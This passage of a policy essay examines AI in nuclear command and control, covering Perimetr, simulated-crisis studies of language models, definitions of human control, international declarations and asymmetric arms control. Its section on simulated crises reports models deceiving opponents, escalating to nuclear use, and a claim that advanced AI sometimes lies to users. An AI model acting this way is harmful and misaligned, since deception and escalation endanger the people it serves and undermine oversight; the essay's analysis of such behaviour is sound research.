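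The Soviet original, Perimetr, was less automatic than many writers suppose. Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic system, but the military preferred one that kept an officer in control of the last step. Soviet leaders first had to switch Perimetr on. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions, an officer in an underground post could launch rockets that broadcast the firing order to surviving missile silos.

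Rombach complains that stories like this, along with films such as *Dr. Strangelove*, distract from more likely uses of AI, such as maintenance and early warning. Scharre's opening speech in the debate mentioned Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Rombach also describes a case in which fiction helped. After seeing *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer, Ronald Reagan asked his top military adviser whether this could happen. The adviser told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought, and in 1984 the administration issued a classified directive on computer security.

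The literature leans towards pessimism. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin used the chatbot Perplexity to search for work published since 2022. It found several hundred items, and he judged the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems to be negative, mainly because of fears about escalation. His method was rough, and he excluded articles that came from the US military or described its views, which probably removed many of AI's supporters.

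### How AI could affect its users

An accurate system can still make its users' judgement worse. Ariel Phuphaphantakarn, in the same volume by Ahmed and colleagues, starts from a standard model of situational awareness in which people notice their surroundings, understand them and predict what will happen next. AI could interfere at each stage. It might invent facts or repeat an enemy's forgery. Drone images and other data might overwhelm an operator, which extends the problem of information complexity that Hersman and colleagues described. AI could also make people anxious, and they might then accept its output without checking it.

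Anxiety matters most for Mineiro's argument about time. Leaders who believe that an enemy's AI works at machine speed may feel they have to act at once, even when their own AI has given them extra minutes. Claims that AI threatens their retaliatory forces could add to the pressure, whether or not they are true. Phuphaphantakarn recommends training officers to manage stress and recognise system failures. Written guidance could also remind officers that they may not have to act instantly.

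Phuphaphantakarn did not test how often AI has these effects. In an experiment, researchers could give two groups the same warning and the same amount of time, but tell only one group that the enemy uses AI.

### Language models in simulated crises

Recent studies have put language models in charge of simulated nuclear forces. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their 30 options, adapted from Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

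The models tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about what they believed. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but occurred, and the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. No model gave in or withdrew, although some reduced their level of violence. Deadlines changed the results. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of the games with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one.

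These results do not show what a model would advise a real president. Only 18 games were between different models. Every game had a winner, which may have encouraged aggressive play. The game also let the models bluff their opponents, which is different from lying to their own users, as Scharre warned advanced AI sometimes does.

A separate project by CSIS and the company Scale AI tested whether models give consistent advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, each in versions with different countries and wordings. Each model answered every version five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

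All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets models vary their answers, which probably explains part of the inconsistency. The 43% measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the questions had no correct answers. The inconsistency is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a model to recommend a response, since a leader who asked twice might get different advice.

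War-gaming is a more promising use, because planners can run a scenario many times and study the differences. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which builds on the King's College London work, suggests that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think differently about escalation. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions. But Payne warns that planners must first compare the models' behaviour with people's.

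### Which claims have dated

Scharre's claim that AI is blind in situations outside its training data is now too broad. Payne's models handled invented crises, interpreted their opponents' behaviour and changed tactics under a deadline. A current language model could also consider, as Petrov did, that five missiles made little sense as a surprise attack. Jensen and colleagues' results give more support to Scharre's claim about reliability, since the models could discuss a crisis fluently and still change their answers. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the exact figures may have changed.

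Nobody has data on nuclear war, but this matters more for some tasks than for others. Rombach notes that Russia has collected decades of satellite data on natural phenomena that can look like missile launches. Recent wars have also produced many records of air and missile defence. Engineers can use such data to improve signal processing. The data are much less useful for predicting when a government will decide to launch a nuclear attack, so Scharre's objection to using AI for this still stands.

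Scharre said in the debate that the reason a model gives for its answer may not be the real cause, and that point has also held up. Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, which is useful for studying how they present their choices. But an officer who read a convincing explanation of a missile warning would still need another way to check whether the warning was true.

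## What human control over nuclear use means and whether states can agree on it

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. It lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. The seven have not agreed on a definition, and "human control" can mean at least three things:

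- Launch authority: nobody can launch a nuclear weapon without a person's order.
- Informed judgement: the people who decide understand what machines report to them and can reject it.
- Accountability: someone answers for each step that led to the decision, including the information behind it.

A state can keep launch authority and lose the other two. Suppose only the president can order a launch, and the president orders one because faulty software reports an attack. A person has given the order, but that person had no means of checking the report, and nobody can later establish whose error caused it.

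Even specialists use the terms for human control loosely. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A person "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the machine does not need their approval. In PONI's 2025 debate, Mineiro spoke of a human "on the loop" making the launch decision. She clearly meant that a person must decide, but with a human "on the loop" as the Pentagon defines it, a machine could fire unless someone stopped it.

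### The Patriot shootdowns and the problem of blame

Scharre's main example in the debate was the Patriot, a highly automated American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators were nominally in control but could not exercise informed judgement. According to Scharre's account in the CSIS transcript, they did not understand the system, it met conditions it could not handle, and in practice the machine was in control.

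Scharre did not say who was held responsible for the mistake. The crews are easy to identify, but blaming them would not explain why the system misread the aircraft. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because a president has advisers and usually more time than an air defence crew. But a president facing a missile warning would also depend on automated systems that few people in the room could question.

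Later in the debate, an audience member asked who should answer for an AI failure. Mineiro replied that responsibility always comes back to the person who makes the decision. Williams, who was moderating, asked whether we would always know who that was, and Mineiro said that for nuclear use the command authority is always known. Williams then asked about a case where AI had contributed to the president's picture of events and something went wrong. Mineiro said investigators would not always be able to trace who was responsible.

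This was a significant concession, because Mineiro wanted AI in nearly all of NC3 except the launch order. Her position preserves a president's launch authority but leaves the president accountable for a decision whose causes nobody may be able to trace.

### AI outside the nuclear system

Even if states keep AI out of NC3, AI in conventional networks can still influence a nuclear decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, warned in a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association that leaders may not know when this has happened. Even a language model used for routine analysis could affect what they believe about a crisis. A small error in one system can spread to others and grow, and people under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

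Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president would then at least know which claims need checking. Disclosure would be harder to apply to an assessment that drew on dozens of earlier reports, some partly written by AI. Shanahan also wants the military to map how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, raised a similar concern in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Isabelle Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 32 experts. The study began because NTI's science advisers worried that a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", since technology can corrupt the information people rely on. Several interviewees feared that an enemy could attack the president's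 information, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". One pointed out that a language model can produce a polished briefing instantly, and a president might assume that experienced staff had already weighed its contents.

Shaw and colleagues present these as the views of individual experts rather than a consensus, and interviews cannot show how likely such failures are. But however often they occur, a rule about who gives the order cannot correct a false report that reaches that person.

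### What governments have promised

At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI more carefully. They did not define human control, and the sentence does not cover early warning, intelligence, targeting or the advice a leader receives. The agreement is not binding and does not provide for inspections.

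Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must take "positive" action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The clause does not address how the president reached the decision. A missile officer who turned a key on a valid order would satisfy it even if the order was based on a false warning.

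Some declarations are broader. The Arms Control Association has collected the main ones:

| Declaration | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Information and execution |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | "execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
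| China, November 2025 | People take "the ultimate responsibility" and control relevant weapons | Accountability, without singling out nuclear weapons |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | No particular stage |
| US, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution |

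"Informing" is the most useful word in the table because it extends human control to warning and intelligence. But an analyst who forwards an AI summary without being able to check it is also, in a sense, a human in the loop. Shanahan points out that the 2022 paper does not mention AI. The State Department put the same wording in a draft of its declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

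The United States affirms "human control" over nuclear decisions but prefers the term "human judgement" for conventional force, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). One reason for preferring "judgement" is that an operator can rarely control a weapon continuously from launch to impact.

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have yet to specify which actions must stay under human control. They suggest that published nuclear procedures could make the discussion more concrete. Russia's doctrine, for example, refers to the receipt of data on missile launches and to judgements about how serious a conventional threat is. Negotiators could ask whether software may assess the launch data or judge the threat. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear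 use, and an executive council advises it. Negotiators could ask whether AI may draft that advice.

### How PONI's speakers read the pledges

Williams ended the debate by telling the audience to watch what the Biden–Xi statement would mean in practice. Russia, she said, had historically been reluctant to endorse a human-in-the-loop statement, and she suggested raising the subject if Washington and Moscow resumed arms control talks. Scharre called Xi's agreement "a huge diplomatic win" but wanted it turned into internal guidance on what militaries may and may not do with AI. Andrews, the Mid-Career Cadre member on the panel, worried that rivals might still feel they were losing an AI race in NC3.

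Russia's position has since become clearer. In comments to the United Nations dated December 2024, it accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons that use AI. It opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. That is a reasonable objection to a vague text, though negotiators could answer it by defining the terms. Russia's 2026 statement goes further than its earlier silence on nuclear weapons, but the quoted passage does not mention AI. The statement is also unilateral, so Williams's description of a country reluctant to join others in a pledge still fits.

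### The diplomatic record in 2026

After a summit in Beijing in May, Donald Trump said he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation. The Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Later that month, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

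The two presidents made more progress on AI. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

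Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That covers far more than nuclear weapons, which he did not mention. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and might include a person who only watches a screen. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

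Talks among larger groups of countries have produced less. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened a UN agreement on autonomous weapons in November, leaving open whether future rules would be binding. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

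### Is an unverifiable pledge worth having?

An inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer is judging a warning or just approving what software recommends. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, acknowledges that international limits on AI would be hard to verify and suggests that states also restrain themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that existing initiatives do not adequately address AI systems that support decisions. A pledge about launch could even do harm if it persuaded leaders that they had dealt with the whole problem.

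Shanahan wants leaders to affirm human control publicly, because he thinks even the impression among rivals that a state is handing nuclear decisions to AI could be destabilising. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a deal made now could remain relevant for years. Companies have also published some of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to without exposing military secrets.

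*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes that the major nuclear powers go beyond a declaration and make a commitment, ideally binding, with regular reports on AI in nuclear operations and independent audits. It also calls for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Audits would make a pledge more credible, but they would require governments to show outsiders some of their most secret systems.

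The value of a pledge therefore depends on what it forbids. Few leaders want to give up their own launch authority, so a promise to keep it is fairly believable without inspections but changes little. States would be more tempted to cheat on promises to limit AI in warning and planning, where it could give a military a real advantage. Those promises would reassure a rival much less, though officials could still cite them at home when opposing a risky project.

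### Williams's case for asymmetric bargains

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, set the same ceilings for both countries, including 1,550 deployed warheads each. It expired in February 2026 without a successor. Equal ceilings are harder to negotiate among the United States, Russia and China, because their arsenals differ and China's is still growing.

Williams has explored an alternative, asymmetric arms control, in which each side accepts limits on a different capability. She applied the idea to hypersonic glide vehicles, which are fast and can manoeuvre on their way to a target, in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. She later wrote the CSIS report *Integrated Arms Control in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2022) with Hersman and Suzanne Claeys. The report treats arms control as complementing deterrence rather than replacing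 it.

Russia could, for example, limit those gliders in exchange for American limits on missile interceptors. Russia fears that American missile defences could one day weaken its ability to retaliate, and gliders are one way around them. The United States fears weapons that its warning systems may struggle to follow. The trade would reduce some of what worries each side, whereas an equal cap on gliders would do nothing about Russia's fear. Inspectors could count both gliders and interceptors. The hard part would be agreeing how many interceptors one glider is worth, since there is no objective answer. American politics would be another obstacle, because Trump has promised a much larger missile defence, the Golden Dome.

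Days before New START expired, Williams argued in a CSIS commentary that its end would not necessarily bring an arms race or a massive American build-up, and might be an opportunity for a new era of arms control. Weeks earlier, she and her co-editors of *Project Atom 2025* had concluded that the United States may need more varied nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific. The two positions are compatible if new regional weapons give the United States something to trade, but those weapons could also give China a reason to build more.

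Kimball sees no new era so far. He says the Trump administration promised one after the treaty expired but had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons by September 2026. Perry World House also finds governments investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, and cites the Golden Dome and France's plan for a larger arsenal. Ten months is too short to refute Williams, who wrote only of an opportunity, but it does show that removing an old treaty is not enough to produce a new one.

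### Could such a trade include AI?

In the volume by Ahmed and colleagues, Fishberg explains why AI does not fit traditional arms control. Nuclear material gives off a signature that inspectors can detect, but an algorithm does not. Data centres have many civilian uses, and anyone with access to software can copy or alter it almost instantly. The chemical and biological weapons treaties offer only partial lessons. Fishberg wants states to develop new norms and extend the nuclear taboo to "unverifiable AI", meaning AI whose reliability engineers cannot prove.

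His proposal would give negotiators a common technical standard, but it would not let them verify whether a rival was complying. American engineers might prove to their own government that a warning system met its requirements. To convince Moscow, they would have to reveal the system's design and show that the military was running the software they had tested. Even then, a software update the next day could invalidate the demonstration.

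The reasoning behind asymmetric trades carries over to AI, since one country may fear faster tracking of its missiles while another fears automated retaliation. The practice of counting weapons does not carry over. A more practical bargain would limit things that inspectors or satellites can observe, in ways that give people more time to question AI outputs. For instance, the United States might cap its interceptors if China kept its missiles off a launch-on-warning posture, in which a country fires before incoming warheads land. Even this would be difficult, because crews can change a missile's alert status quickly, and Su and colleagues find that states with such postures seem to be holding to them more firmly.
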